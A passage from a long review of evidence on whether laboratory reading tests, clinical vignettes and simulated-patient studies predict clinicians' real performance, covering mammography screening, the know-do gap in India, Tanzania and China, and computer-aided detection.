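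Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the point above which the reader recalls the woman, measured from midway between the centres. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to recall, and a negative c means she is eager to. Both come from the share of cancers recalled (the hit rate) and the share of healthy women recalled (the false-alarm rate):

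d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The pooled rates of Evans and colleagues give:

| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70%, z = 0.524 | 88%, z = 1.175 |
| False-alarm rate | 20%, z = −0.842 | 27%, z = −0.613 |
| d′ | 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37 | 1.175 + 0.613 = 1.79 |
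| c | −½ × (0.524 − 0.842) = 0.16 | −½ × (1.175 − 0.613) = −0.28 |

In the laboratory, the radiologists went from slightly reluctant to recall women to slightly eager, as the rule in the first section predicts. But their discriminability also rose, from 1.37 to about 1.8. If it had stayed at 1.37 while false alarms rose to 27%, they would have missed 23% of the cancers, not 12%. To get down to 12% by lowering the threshold alone, they would have had to recall 42% of the healthy women. The change in threshold therefore accounts for only about seven of the 18 percentage points by which the miss rate fell.

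This result is rough, partly because the clinic's figures come from only 100 readings. If every reading is independent, the 0.4 difference in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.6 either way, so it could be due to chance. The shift in c is also about 0.4, but its margin is only about 0.3. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shift in threshold than for a change in discriminability. Pooling readers with different thresholds can also distort d′ by making the two curves overlap more, and the clinic's figures pool 14 readers while the laboratory's pool six.

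If the loss of discriminability in the clinic is real, it might come from how people search. Evans and colleagues note that people give up looking sooner when targets are rare. A radiologist who stops before her eye reaches a tumour will miss it however low her threshold for reporting one. Interruptions and a long queue could also cut a search short.

Laboratory experiments that changed only the prevalence suggest that it mostly moves the threshold. In Gallas and colleagues' five mammography sets, AUC was nearly the same at every prevalence. Gur's group had found the same in 2003 with 14 readers of chest images, at prevalences from 2% to 28%, although the readers' confidence ratings changed. If low prevalence alone mostly moves the threshold, any real loss of discriminability in the hospital probably had other causes as well.

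### How both results can be right

The way researchers choose the cases can decide which setting looks better. Suppose a radiologist finds a certain kind of cancer four times out of five, both at work and in the laboratory. Her scores will depend on which cancers go into the test set:

| Cancers in the test set | Found at work | Found on re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| Only those she found at work | 100% | 80% |
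| Half she found, half she missed | 50% | 80% |
| Chosen without regard to her reading | 80% | 80% |

The radiologist is equally skilled in the laboratory and the clinic. She appears to do worse in the laboratory in the top row and better in the middle row because the researchers used her clinical decisions to choose the cases and then used those same decisions to score her clinical work.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, built sets like the one in the middle row. Ten Australian readers each re-read 200 mammograms from their own past work. Each set was meant to include ten cancers the reader had found, ten she had missed but a colleague had caught, 20 false alarms and 160 correct all-clears. Five readers had missed too few cancers to fill the quota. For the other five, original sensitivity on these cases was close to 50% by design. Sensitivity tended to be higher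 on re-reading, though not significantly, and the researchers warn that test conditions may inflate it. Selecting so many missed cancers would produce the same pattern even if test conditions had no effect.

Miglioretti and colleagues report average sensitivities of 87% in practice and 69% on the test. The two figures use different reference standards, so the gap is weaker support for Gur's finding than it appears. In practice, the radiologists had to recall women who turned out to have cancer within a year, while on the test they had to recall women whom the expert panel would have recalled, many of whom did not have cancer.

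The same paper also makes a fairer comparison by scoring the test mammograms against cancer diagnosis in both settings. Sensitivity was 72% to 83% on the tests and 73% to 83% when radiologists had read the same mammograms at work. Specificity was 62% to 69% on the tests and 47% to 62% at work. Most of the original readings came from radiologists who did not take the test, so this compares two groups, not individuals. The clinic's specificity on these mammograms was also far below the participants' usual average of 91%. This suggests the test sets included unusually many women whom the clinic had recalled needlessly, which would make the clinic look less accurate than it was.

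If the clinic had found most of the cancers in Gur and colleagues' sets, the comparison favored the clinic, as in the top row of the table. The planted cases don't have this problem because the team chose them before any of the scored readings.

The radiologists may also have had more information in the clinic. According to Soh and colleagues, Gur's readers had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots, in the clinic but not in the laboratory. An earlier study by Rutter and Taplin (2000) also found better performance in the clinic, where radiologists could use ultrasound and magnified views that the test did not include.

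*Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that, in most studies, seeing a woman's earlier mammograms reduces false alarms and leaves the number of cancers found unchanged. A laboratory test that omits them would therefore overstate how often radiologists recall healthy women. Evans's planted cases came with the same images in both settings, and 46% included earlier mammograms, so missing images can't explain the difference between laboratory and clinic. In the clinic, radiologists raised false alarms on a fifth of the planted healthy women, a higher rate than any screening programme would accept, and missing earlier mammograms may help explain why.

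Even with identical data, people could disagree about which setting was better. Counting errors on Evans's balanced set, the laboratory wins, with about 20% wrong against 25%. In a screening population of 10,000 women, of whom 30 have cancer, the same rates would give:

| | Reading as in the clinic | Reading as in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Healthy women recalled | 1,994 | 2,692 |

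A lower miss rate in the laboratory does not by itself mean better screening. The laboratory way of reading would find about five more cancers but recall about 700 more healthy women, or roughly 130 for each extra cancer. In van der Waal and colleagues' Dutch data, each extra cancer found came with about 34 extra abnormal readings. A programme satisfied with the Dutch threshold would therefore prefer the clinic's way of reading. The true number of extra recalls per cancer may be lower than 130, because the healthy women included in the laboratory test were probably harder to clear than most.

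Only one radiologist read each planted case in the clinic, so the 30% depends on which radiologist read which cancer. With 50 cancers, the plausible range is about 19% to 44%. The six radiologists who took part in both settings made 41% of the clinic readings, and an analysis of them alone showed the same pattern with less certainty.

Memory is unlikely to have helped much in any of these studies. In *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations*, 24 experienced radiologists looked at chest X-rays on two occasions, with 20 images repeated. Radiologists at one centre were sure they had seen an average of 2.5 of the repeated images before, and those at the other centre 4.9, which is close to guessing. They were concentrating on the position of a tube, so a striking tumour might be easier to remember.

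Of these comparisons, the planted cases offer the best evidence about missed cancers, because the radiologists believed they were doing routine work and the selection did not favour either setting. These cases suggest that an enriched test makes radiologists look better at finding cancer than they are. Weaker evidence suggests that it also makes them look more prone to false alarms than they are. Gallas and colleagues' laboratory readers likewise found more of the cancers than were found in the trial and raised many more false alarms.

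### The same reader in three settings

Soh and colleagues also tested whether the room affected radiologists' ratings. Five radiologists re-read their mammograms once at their usual workstation and once in a laboratory set up to resemble it. The other five re-read theirs in the laboratory without earlier mammograms. For each radiologist, the researchers measured how closely the new ratings matched the decisions made in routine practice, using Kendall's coefficient of concordance (W), which runs from 0 to 1.

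W is easy to misread. With only two sets of ratings, 0.5 means no relationship at all, and doubling W and subtracting one gives roughly the ordinary rank correlation:

| Comparison | W | Approximate rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and a test at the usual workstation | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Work and a test in the laboratory | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Work and a laboratory test without earlier images | 0.69 | 0.38 |
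| The same laboratory test taken twice | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The last row comes from five other readers, who read one set twice under identical conditions. Each reader's two readings agreed only moderately, and agreement between laboratory and clinical readings was not much lower. Much of the apparent difference between laboratory and clinic may therefore come from radiologists changing their minds about doubtful shadows, which they would also do if they read the same images twice at work.

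Where the radiologists read the cases made almost no difference, and *Radiologist Self-training* found the same in a much larger group. Of 562 first attempts at Australian test sets, radiologists made 325 at workshops and 237 at their workplaces, and scores did not differ significantly between the two settings. Moving a study into a hospital therefore does little to make it realistic if the readers still know that half the cases have something to find and that no patient is waiting for the result.

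### Fading attention in the laboratory and in screening

Researchers can sometimes test a laboratory finding directly in routine practice, as with the supposed decline in radiologists' attention over a long session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014), the reanalysis mentioned in the first section, covered six reader studies with between eight and 22 readers each. Signs of a decline appeared over the course of 100 chest X-rays, 60 X-rays of possible fractures and 100 chest CT scans.

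The decline was largest for the CT scans, which had many images per case and a time limit. It did not appear in sets of 27 to 50 mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope. In the shortest set, sensitivity rose during the session, which the researchers thought might be a warming-up effect.

In English breast screening, two people read each mammogram, usually working through the batch in the same order. If both tire towards the end, the same women get two tired readers. To test whether this leads to missed cancers in routine practice, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2016, at 46 centres covering about 1.2 million women. The second reader went through some batches in the opposite order. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and in 0.87% when they matched, a difference that was not statistically significant.

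That result could mean that attention does not fade, or that it fades too little for changing the order to help. A 2024 analysis of the trial's data supports the first explanation. It found that sensitivity did not change significantly as readers worked through a batch, and that false alarms fell.

The X-ray and CT results would have misled a hospital about what to expect in practice. The laboratory mammogram studies predicted practice better, and they also resembled it more closely, since half of the batches in the trial contained 35 women or fewer. Laboratory evidence was useful here when the image, task and session length matched those in practice, and misleading otherwise.

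### Beyond mammography

There is little evidence comparing laboratory and clinical readings of the same cases for images other than mammograms. A systematic search of studies published by March 2010 found only three that compared clinicians' laboratory readings with their own earlier readings in practice. Two were the mammography studies by Gur's group and by Rutter and Taplin.

The third was on endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a probe down the throat to see how far a tumour has spread. Meining, Dittler and colleagues (2002), in *You get what you expect?*, suspected that new imaging methods look better in early publications partly because the examiners already know a lot about the patient. They had doctors judge videotapes of past examinations. The doctors had been more accurate in the clinic, and their laboratory accuracy improved when they also received clinical information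 about the patient. For this task at least, some of the clinic's advantage came from knowing about the patient.

Egglin and Feinstein (1996) tested how prevalence affects detection, using angiograms (X-rays of blood vessels) from patients who might have a clot in the lung. Readers found 60% of the clots when 20% of the cases had one, and 75% when 60% of the cases had one. This agrees with the mammography results, but the study took place entirely in the laboratory. In the Massachusetts General study described earlier, three radiologists often contradicted their own CT reports, but the study could not show which reading was right.

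Nobody can therefore say with confidence how dermatologists' or pathologists' performance in laboratory studies relates to their performance at work. Researchers studying AI in those fields often borrow the idea of a laboratory effect from mammography. The effect may well apply, but its size and even its direction could differ where disease prevalence, the information available to clinicians and the penalties for error are different.

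### Whether the best readers on the test are the best at work

Miglioretti and colleagues examined whether a test ranks radiologists correctly even if it gets their error rates wrong. The 83 radiologists came from six US regions whose registries link mammograms to cancer diagnoses. Each took one of four tests of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them took a fifth test about two years later. The researchers compared the radiologists' ranks on the test with their ranks in practice, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

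With all the tests combined, the correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither differed clearly from zero. The separate tests gave erratic results:

| Test | Cancers | Difficulty | Radiologists compared on sensitivity | Correlation for sensitivity | Correlation for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Easier | 16 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 15 | Harder | 16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
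| 3 | 30 | Easier | 11 | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 30 | Harder | 15 | −0.51 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 15 | Harder | 20 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Tests 2 and 5 had few cancers, and those were hard to see. Combining these two tests gave the strongest correlation between sensitivity on the test and in the clinic, at 0.46 (plausible range 0.16 to 0.69), when test sensitivity was measured against the experts' recall decisions. For the tests with more cancers, the correlation was close to zero. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that tests reflect practice better when cancers are rarer and harder to see.

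Difficulty is a plausible explanation, because a cancer that everyone finds can't separate good readers from bad ones. The researchers could not say why fewer cancers should help, though readers might behave more as they do at work when the test set looks more like their usual work. But 0.46 is the best of many correlations. On test 4, one version of the sensitivity measure gave a correlation of −0.60, and its plausible range also excluded zero. Taken at face value, that would mean radiologists who did better on the test tended to do worse at work, which is hard to believe. With 11 to 20 radiologists per test, both figures could easily have arisen by chance.

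Smaller studies are a little more encouraging, but they disagree about what the tests predict. Miglioretti and colleagues summarise three of them. Rutter and Taplin compared 27 radiologists' test results with their clinical performance and found a correlation of 0.41 for specificity but no clear correlation for sensitivity. Scott and colleagues (2009) studied 39 British readers and found correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 on several measures. In a later study (2015), Soh's group tested 20 radiologists and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 between clinical audits and two test scores that required readers to locate the cancer, but none for specificity.

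By far the largest comparison comes from England, where 452 people who read for the screening programme agreed to have their records matched with their PERFORMS results, the scheme on which an AI tool later tied with human readers. Each had read at least 4,500 women's mammograms as first reader between 2013 and 2016 and had taken at least five test sets of 60 cases. The correlations between test and practice were:

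| Measure | Correlation | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.179 | 3.2% |
| Women recalled | 0.146 | 2.1% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 0.263 | 6.9% |

The right-hand column is the correlation squared. All three correlations were statistically significant, but with 452 readers even a weak correlation will be significant. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.179 means that the better of two readers on the test will also have the higher detection rate at work about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A hospital that used such a test to decide which radiologists could overrule an AI tool would choose only slightly better than at random.

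### What noise does to a correlation

These weak correlations don't prove that skill on a test is unrelated to skill at work. Both scores contain a lot of luck, and luck in either one pulls the correlation towards zero. The expected result is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test score × reliability of the work score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose that radiologists' true sensitivity varies with a standard deviation of six percentage points, and that the true correlation between sensitivity on the test and at work is 1. The radiologists in Miglioretti and colleagues' study had an average of 26 cancers each in their work records when they took one of the first four tests. At a sensitivity of 87%, luck alone would move a score based on 26 cancers by about 6.6 points, so its reliability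 is about 0.45. Luck would move a score on a test with 15 cancers by about 11 points, so its reliability is about 0.23.

√(0.23 × 0.45) ≈ 0.32

Even a perfect relationship would then show up as a correlation of about 0.32, or about 0.71 with 100 cancers in both the test and the work record. These figures assume a six-point spread, and a larger spread would raise both. A correlation of 0.15 from data like these is therefore compatible with either a fairly strong relationship or none.

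Chance also affects the English data. A reader with the minimum of 4,500 first readings would find about 35 cancers, and chance would move her detection rate by about 1.3 per 1,000 women. The actual rates had a standard deviation of 1.55 per 1,000. For readers near the minimum, chance could therefore account for about 70% of the variation in the detection rate, which the test was supposed to predict. Some of the rest may come from differences among the women screened, since cancer is more common in some places than in others. The detection rate also does not directly measure the cancers a reader missed, which may take years to appear.

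Noise in the scores is a reason not to dismiss the tests, but a hospital manager who wants to know how well one radiologist performs still has only the noisy score to go on. Even if the true correlation between test and clinical performance is 0.6, she would learn little from one sitting with 15 cancers. Longer tests would help her more than better theories of the laboratory effect.

### Using tests to find weak readers

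Screening programmes mostly use these tests to find readers who perform poorly, which is easier than ranking everyone. PERFORMS flags readers whose scores fall far below those of the main group. In the English comparison, 56 of the 452 readers had been flagged at least once. In routine screening, the flagged readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the other 396 readers (P = .002). The two groups recalled similar proportions of women (5.5% and 5.3%), but 14% of the women recalled by flagged readers had cancer, compared with 17% for the other readers.

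The flagged readers found fewer cancers but did not recall fewer healthy women, which suggests that they were worse at telling cancer from normal tissue and not just more reluctant to recall. Over 5,000 mammograms, the difference comes to three or four cancers, some of which the second reader would catch.

The flag is more useful for comparing groups than for judging individuals. Detection rates within each group had a standard deviation of 1.5 per 1,000, about twice the gap between the groups. A randomly chosen flagged reader would have a lower detection rate than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 63% of the time. That is enough to justify reviewing a reader's work or offering training, but not stopping them from reading. About a fifth of the invited readers declined, and if weak readers were more likely to decline, the real gap could be larger.

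Tests also have advantages over records from practice. A radiologist may need years to see enough cancers for an audit to measure her accuracy reliably, and her skill may change in the meantime. Miglioretti and colleagues point out that most US facilities can't link their mammograms to cancer registries, so they never learn about many of the cancers they missed. A test produces a result the same day, and a programme can use it before a new reader starts reading patients' mammograms.

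Evans and colleagues suggest using planted cases for routine audit, which would combine known answers with normal working conditions. Such an audit would suit a whole department better than a single radiologist. Estimating one radiologist's miss rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 cancers if she misses a fifth of them. Their study planted 50 cancers among 14 radiologists in nine months, and at that pace one radiologist would need about 13 years to read 60. Planting cases faster would make cancers more common in the queue, and the radiologists might then find a larger share of them.

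## Whether written cases and simulated patients predict care of real patients

Many of the language-model studies described earlier scored physicians on vignettes, so it matters whether a doctor's answers about a written case match her care of a patient in the room. Because a consultation, unlike a mammogram, leaves only notes to review, researchers who want to make this comparison have to supply simulated patients.

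### Sending an actor to the clinic

The usual method uses a standardised patient, an actor trained to present one illness in the same way to every clinician. Clinicians agree to take part, but nobody tells them which patient is the actor. The actor describes the symptoms, answers questions from a script, and afterwards completes a checklist of what the clinician asked, examined and prescribed. The same clinician works through a vignette of the same illness, often weeks before or after the visit, and the researchers compare the two scores.

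A vignette measures clinicians' knowledge, since they know they are being tested, while a visit from an actor posing as a patient measures their practice. If the scores agreed, researchers could replace the actors with vignettes. UCSF (2004) describes using actors as relatively accurate but expensive and complicated.

Actors can't fake a heart murmur or a broken wrist. They also normally visit only once, so their checklists record the clinician's first attempt and none of her later corrections.

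### American doctors did slightly better in the clinic

The best-known evidence for vignettes comes from *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (Peabody, Luck and colleagues, 2000). The researchers sent actors to 20 internal medicine physicians, some still in training, at two Veterans Affairs medical centres. The actors presented simple and complex versions of four common conditions: low back pain, diabetes, chronic obstructive lung disease and coronary artery disease. That gave eight cases per physician and 160 scores for each method. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reports that physicians recognised the actors about 3% of the time. The review also gives results for preventive care, such as asking about smoking, apparently from the same 20 physicians.

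| Share of recommended steps completed | Actor's checklist | Vignette | Medical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All care for the four conditions | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| Preventive care | 62% | 48% | 46% |

The physicians left out 29% of recommended care in their vignette answers and 24% in their visits with the actors, according to the actors' records. The vignettes therefore made the physicians look slightly worse than they were, perhaps because a doctor examining a sore back does several things out of habit that she wouldn't think to write down.

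A larger study followed in 2004 at two Veterans Affairs centres and two private ones. According to the abstract of *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, 144 of 163 eligible physicians agreed to participate. UCSF reports that 116 took part and that computerised vignettes again came closer to the actors' checklists than medical records did.

Being more accurate than the medical record is a low standard. In one study that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed, records contained only 70% of the necessary care that actors had seen doctors give. Peabody told UCSF that "the paper trail is probably not a very representative way" to assess a visit. These gaps in records add to the doubt about the urgent care study described earlier, in which raters judged physicians from the record alone.

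### What an average can hide

Hrisos and colleagues searched for studies published up to August 2004 and found only four reports that tested vignettes against direct observation or actors playing patients. They judged the evidence inconclusive, partly because they objected to comparing average scores. If a doctor completes eight of ten recommended steps on paper and eight with a patient, but only six of those steps are the same, her two scores match even though the vignette was wrong about four steps.

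In a Dutch study from 1987, 25 general practitioners handled a urinary tract infection both in a written vignette and with an actor playing the patient. They completed an average of 9.9 steps on the vignette and 10.0 with the actor. However, on the vignette they took obligatory steps less often, and less important or superfluous steps more often, than they did with the actor.

A 1980 study of 30 Canadian pharmacists is more worrying, because they made mistakes with an actor that they did not make on the written vignettes. On the vignettes, the pharmacists chose their actions from a printed list. By the review's figures, they ticked about two-thirds of the essential steps that they left out with the actor, but only 30% of the forbidden steps that they took with the actor. Hrisos and colleagues suspect that the list helped the pharmacists recognise good answers that they would not have thought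 of unaided. A multiple-choice vignette would have the same weakness.

Later reviewers have been more confident, with little more evidence. *Vignette Research Methodology*, a narrative review from 2022, concludes that vignettes are a valid way to describe clinicians' decisions. It relies mainly on work by Peabody's group, which covered common outpatient conditions in American clinics. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* (2015) pointed out that nobody had validated vignettes for assessing how clinicians manage complex emergencies.

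### Childhood diarrhoea in Bihar

The results from India are very different from the American ones. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, tested 340 health care practitioners in rural Bihar, 80% of whom had no medical degree. In one vignette, a father sought help for his two-year-old son, who had had loose stools for two days. One interviewer read scripted answers to the practitioner's questions while another recorded what the practitioner asked. In a second vignette, the child had pneumonia.

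The researchers then randomly assigned each practitioner an unannounced visit from an actor playing the father of a child who was at home with one of the two illnesses. Parents in India often seek treatment without bringing the child, and using an absent child put no real child at risk.

The child with diarrhoea needed oral rehydration salts, a cheap and widely available powder that prevents dehydration. The child with pneumonia needed antibiotics and hospital care.

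| | Vignette | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Diarrhoea** | | |
| Gave rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Gave rehydration salts and no unnecessary drugs | 3.5% | 0% |
| Gave potentially harmful drugs and no rehydration salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| **Pneumonia** | | |
| Gave antibiotics, with or without other drugs | 83.5% | 64.2% |
| Gave other treatment but no antibiotics | 11.8% | 14.8% |
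| Gave no treatment | 4.7% | 21.0% |

The share of practitioners who failed to offer rehydration salts was 28% on the vignette and 83% with the actor. Most had already shown in the interview that they knew about the salts, so a training course on the treatment would have taught them little.

Mohanan and colleagues describe the gap for pneumonia as small, because the share of practitioners who gave other treatment without antibiotics rose by only three percentage points. If practitioners who gave nothing are included, the share who gave no antibiotics rose from 16% to 36%. Some of this increase may have been good judgement. A third of the practitioners asked the father to bring the child in, and declining to treat a child with breathing trouble without an examination is not obviously a mistake.

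Measured diagnostic accuracy can depend heavily on whether practitioners are asked for a diagnosis. When asked for one in the diarrhoea vignette, 74% gave the right answer, which was easy because the local word for the illness means loose stools. Only 11 of the 178 practitioners who saw the diarrhoea actor told him any diagnosis, and six of those were right. The other 167 may well have had a diagnosis in mind, but the actor could report only what he was told. A vignette can also give credit for a diagnosis that the practitioner would never tell a real patient.

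Lack of formal training doesn't explain the gap. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with private providers in Bihar and the richer state of Karnataka, reported in *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing*. According to CIDRAP's *Study highlights gaps between antibiotic knowledge, appropriate prescribing*, the 2,282 providers included fully qualified doctors, and the actors presented the same case of viral diarrhoea as the vignette. Seventy percent of providers prescribed antibiotics, which do nothing for a virus. Among those whose vignette answers showed they knew this, 62% still prescribed them. If every provider had known this and prescribed at that same rate, the overall rate would have fallen by only eight percentage points.

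### Delhi and Tanzania

*Money for Nothing* (Das and Hammer, 2005) had already found a similar gap among doctors in Delhi. Das and Hammer tested the doctors on vignettes and, a month later, sat in on their consultations. The doctors did less for patients than they knew they should, but those who knew more tended to do more, so vignette scores partly predicted who gave better care.

However, ranking the two groups of doctors by their vignette scores would have put them in the wrong order. Private doctors without full qualifications scored lower on the vignettes than the better-qualified doctors in public clinics but gave better care on average.

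Doctors know they are being watched when an observer sits in, but not when an actor poses as a patient. Leonard and Masatu (2008), in *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, measured how doctors' behaviour changes when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). In the Arusha region of Tanzania, a doctor from the research team sat in on consultations and recorded which of the questions and examinations required by national guidelines were carried out. The team also interviewed patients as they left some of the clinics, to learn what happened before the observer arrived.

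The average doctor completed about half of the recommended steps. The share rose by ten percentage points when the observer first arrived, then gradually fell back while the observer was still in the room. The doctors had the same training, equipment and kinds of patients throughout, so they could have provided the extra care all along. If doctors in Delhi reacted the same way, Das and Hammer's observations understate the gap there. A vignette session may be too short for the extra effort to wear off.

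Leonard and Masatu also give two possible explanations, unrelated to effort, for a gap between vignettes and observed practice. Some doctors may be good at describing an examination but poor at carrying it out. Patients also differ, and a doctor whose patients mostly have colds has less reason to ask a long list of questions. Using actors as patients removes the differences between patients, because every clinician sees the same case, but doesn't address the difference between describing an examination and carrying it out.

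### Why vignettes work better in some places

Incentives probably account for part of the difference. In Bihar, practitioners in public facilities asked the actors a smaller share of the essential questions than private ones did. The shortfall was 16 percentage points for diarrhoea and 25 for pneumonia after the researchers adjusted for knowledge and workload. *The Quality of Medical Care in Low-Income Countries* (2011) attributes the larger gap in the public sector to fixed salaries, which reward effort poorly. It also cites evidence of a gap in a rich country, the Netherlands. In Tanzania, doctors at some organisations hardly changed their behaviour when the observer arrived, which Leonard and Masatu take as a sign that they were already working close to their best.

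Financial incentives can also lead doctors to provide unneeded care. Most Tanzanian doctors ordered more laboratory tests when the observer arrived, but doctors at one organisation ordered fewer. Leonard and Masatu say that people suspected this organisation of selling patients tests they didn't need. In India, though, neither profits from selling antibiotics nor shortages of the recommended treatment were the main reason for prescribing antibiotics, according to Duke University's account of the 2025 experiment.

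Heavy workloads only partly explain why practitioners in Bihar asked so few questions. Those who worked longer weeks asked fewer, by two or three percentage points for every extra ten hours. But practitioners saw only 17 to 20 patients a day on average, and spent 1.6 minutes with the father of the child with diarrhoea and 2.9 minutes with the father of the child with pneumonia. At that pace, a full day's patients would take less than an hour, so they had time to ask more questions.

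The American physicians were staff, faculty and trainees at large medical centres, where colleagues could see their work. This probably kept what they did with patients close to what they knew, but Peabody and colleagues did not measure the physicians' incentives. Other American clinics may also differ from the four they studied.

Even within one country, vignettes may poorly predict how individual clinicians treat patients. For *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, researchers in seven Chinese provinces sent actors on 720 visits to urban primary care clinics and later gave the same clinicians matching cases on a computer. On a scale where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement, agreement was 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. The researchers could match only 146 computer scores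 to visits, and the clinicians who completed both parts may not be typical. Still, a manager could not have used the computer cases to tell which clinicians ordered the right tests for patients.

### Who gathers the facts

Most of these validation studies scored the steps clinicians took, whereas most language-model studies score the diagnosis. A clinician can skip many recommended steps and still diagnose correctly. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, actors describing symptoms of diabetes made 97 visits to clinics in rural China. The clinicians completed only 17% of the recommended questions and examinations, yet 80% of those who gave a diagnosis named diabetes. About a third gave the correct treatment. A good vignette score for diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a clinician would choose the correct treatment.

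Vignettes also differ in how much information they supply. In Bihar, practitioners had to ask for each fact, and 87% failed to ask whether there was blood in the child's stools, which would have pointed to dysentery. A vignette that supplies the full history, like those in the simplest studies, might state that there was no blood, so readers would not have to ask. The gap between such a vignette and practice could be larger than the one Mohanan and colleagues measured, because their vignette still tested whether practitioners asked.

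Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor diagnoses an illness correctly 90% of the time when she has one key fact and 40% of the time when she doesn't. With real patients she asks the question that reveals it in 60% of visits. Her accuracy at the first visit is then:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

A vignette that supplies the fact would put her accuracy at 90%, which is 20 points too high. But patients who don't improve often come back. If she corrects half of her wrong diagnoses at a second visit, 85% of her patients end up with the right one, and the vignette is only five points too high. For a harder illness, a vignette could underestimate accuracy. A doctor who solves a fifth of such cases in one sitting might solve many more after a few weeks of tests and a call to a specialist. These studies can't measure how much follow-up helps, because the actors who play the patients don't come back.

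In a comparison with an AI tool, the same vignette can therefore exaggerate a doctor's skill at gathering information and leave out her chance to correct herself at later visits. Which effect is larger depends on the illness. Missed questions probably matter more for an ear infection in a busy clinic, and later visits probably matter more for a slow and puzzling disease.

A good vignette score is also weak evidence that a clinician would correct an AI tool's mistakes at work. A provider who rejects antibiotics for viral diarrhoea on paper can recognise a bad recommendation, but in the 2025 experiment, most providers with that knowledge prescribed the antibiotics themselves.

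## Whether improvements found in studies appear in everyday care

People who defend laboratory studies can concede that the error rates are wrong. They can still trust the gap between working with a tool and working without it, because, as the first section explained, a distortion that affects both equally should cancel out. If test conditions add d₁ to the error rate without the tool and d₂ to the rate with it, then:

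gap in the laboratory = gap in practice + (d₁ − d₂)

Even a good tool may reduce errors by a different number of percentage points in the laboratory than in the clinic. Suppose software finds a third of the cancers that radiologists miss in both settings. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory and 30% in the clinic, so the software would lower the miss rates by four and ten percentage points respectively. A relative reduction in errors may therefore carry over to the clinic when the reduction in percentage points doesn't.

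Several technologies now have results from both studies and ordinary care, so the defence can be checked against them.

### Computer-aided detection

The best-known failure is computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare raised payments for its use in 2002. By 2008, American radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

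Much of the early evidence on computer-aided detection (CAD) measured the software's performance, not that of radiologists using it. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) reported that CAD marked 89 of 115 cancers that radiologists had missed on earlier mammograms. CAD could have helped radiologists find at most those 89 cancers, and only if they had acted on every correct mark.

Tests with actual readers found a smaller benefit and an obvious drawback. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD software. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women whose cancer appeared after a normal screening result, so someone had already missed these cancers. The table compares this test with two large studies of American practice.

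| | Laboratory test | Seven US facilities, 1998–2002 | US practice, 2003–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found without CAD | 32% | 80% | 87% |
| Cancers found with CAD | 42% | 84% | 85% |
| False alarms without CAD | 17% | 9.8% | 8.6% |
| False alarms with CAD | 24% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

The middle column comes from a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. The team reported in 2007 that computer-aided detection (CAD) did not improve accuracy at the sites using it (AuntMinnie, *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*). Biopsies rose by about 20% after the seven facilities installed CAD, while cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. The team estimated that CAD would lead to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

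The laboratory test predicted the rise in false alarms fairly well. Its prediction about sensitivity is harder to judge from these facilities, because only 156 of the women screened there with CAD had cancer. The observed gain in sensitivity was 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the ten-point gain from the laboratory falls just within the range.

The right-hand column comes from a 2015 study of about 500,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without. A ten-point gain in sensitivity is far outside the study's margin of error. Among the 107 radiologists who read both ways, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83% against 90%), though this was a subgroup analysis and chance could have exaggerated the difference. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never spread, but no more invasive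 cancer.

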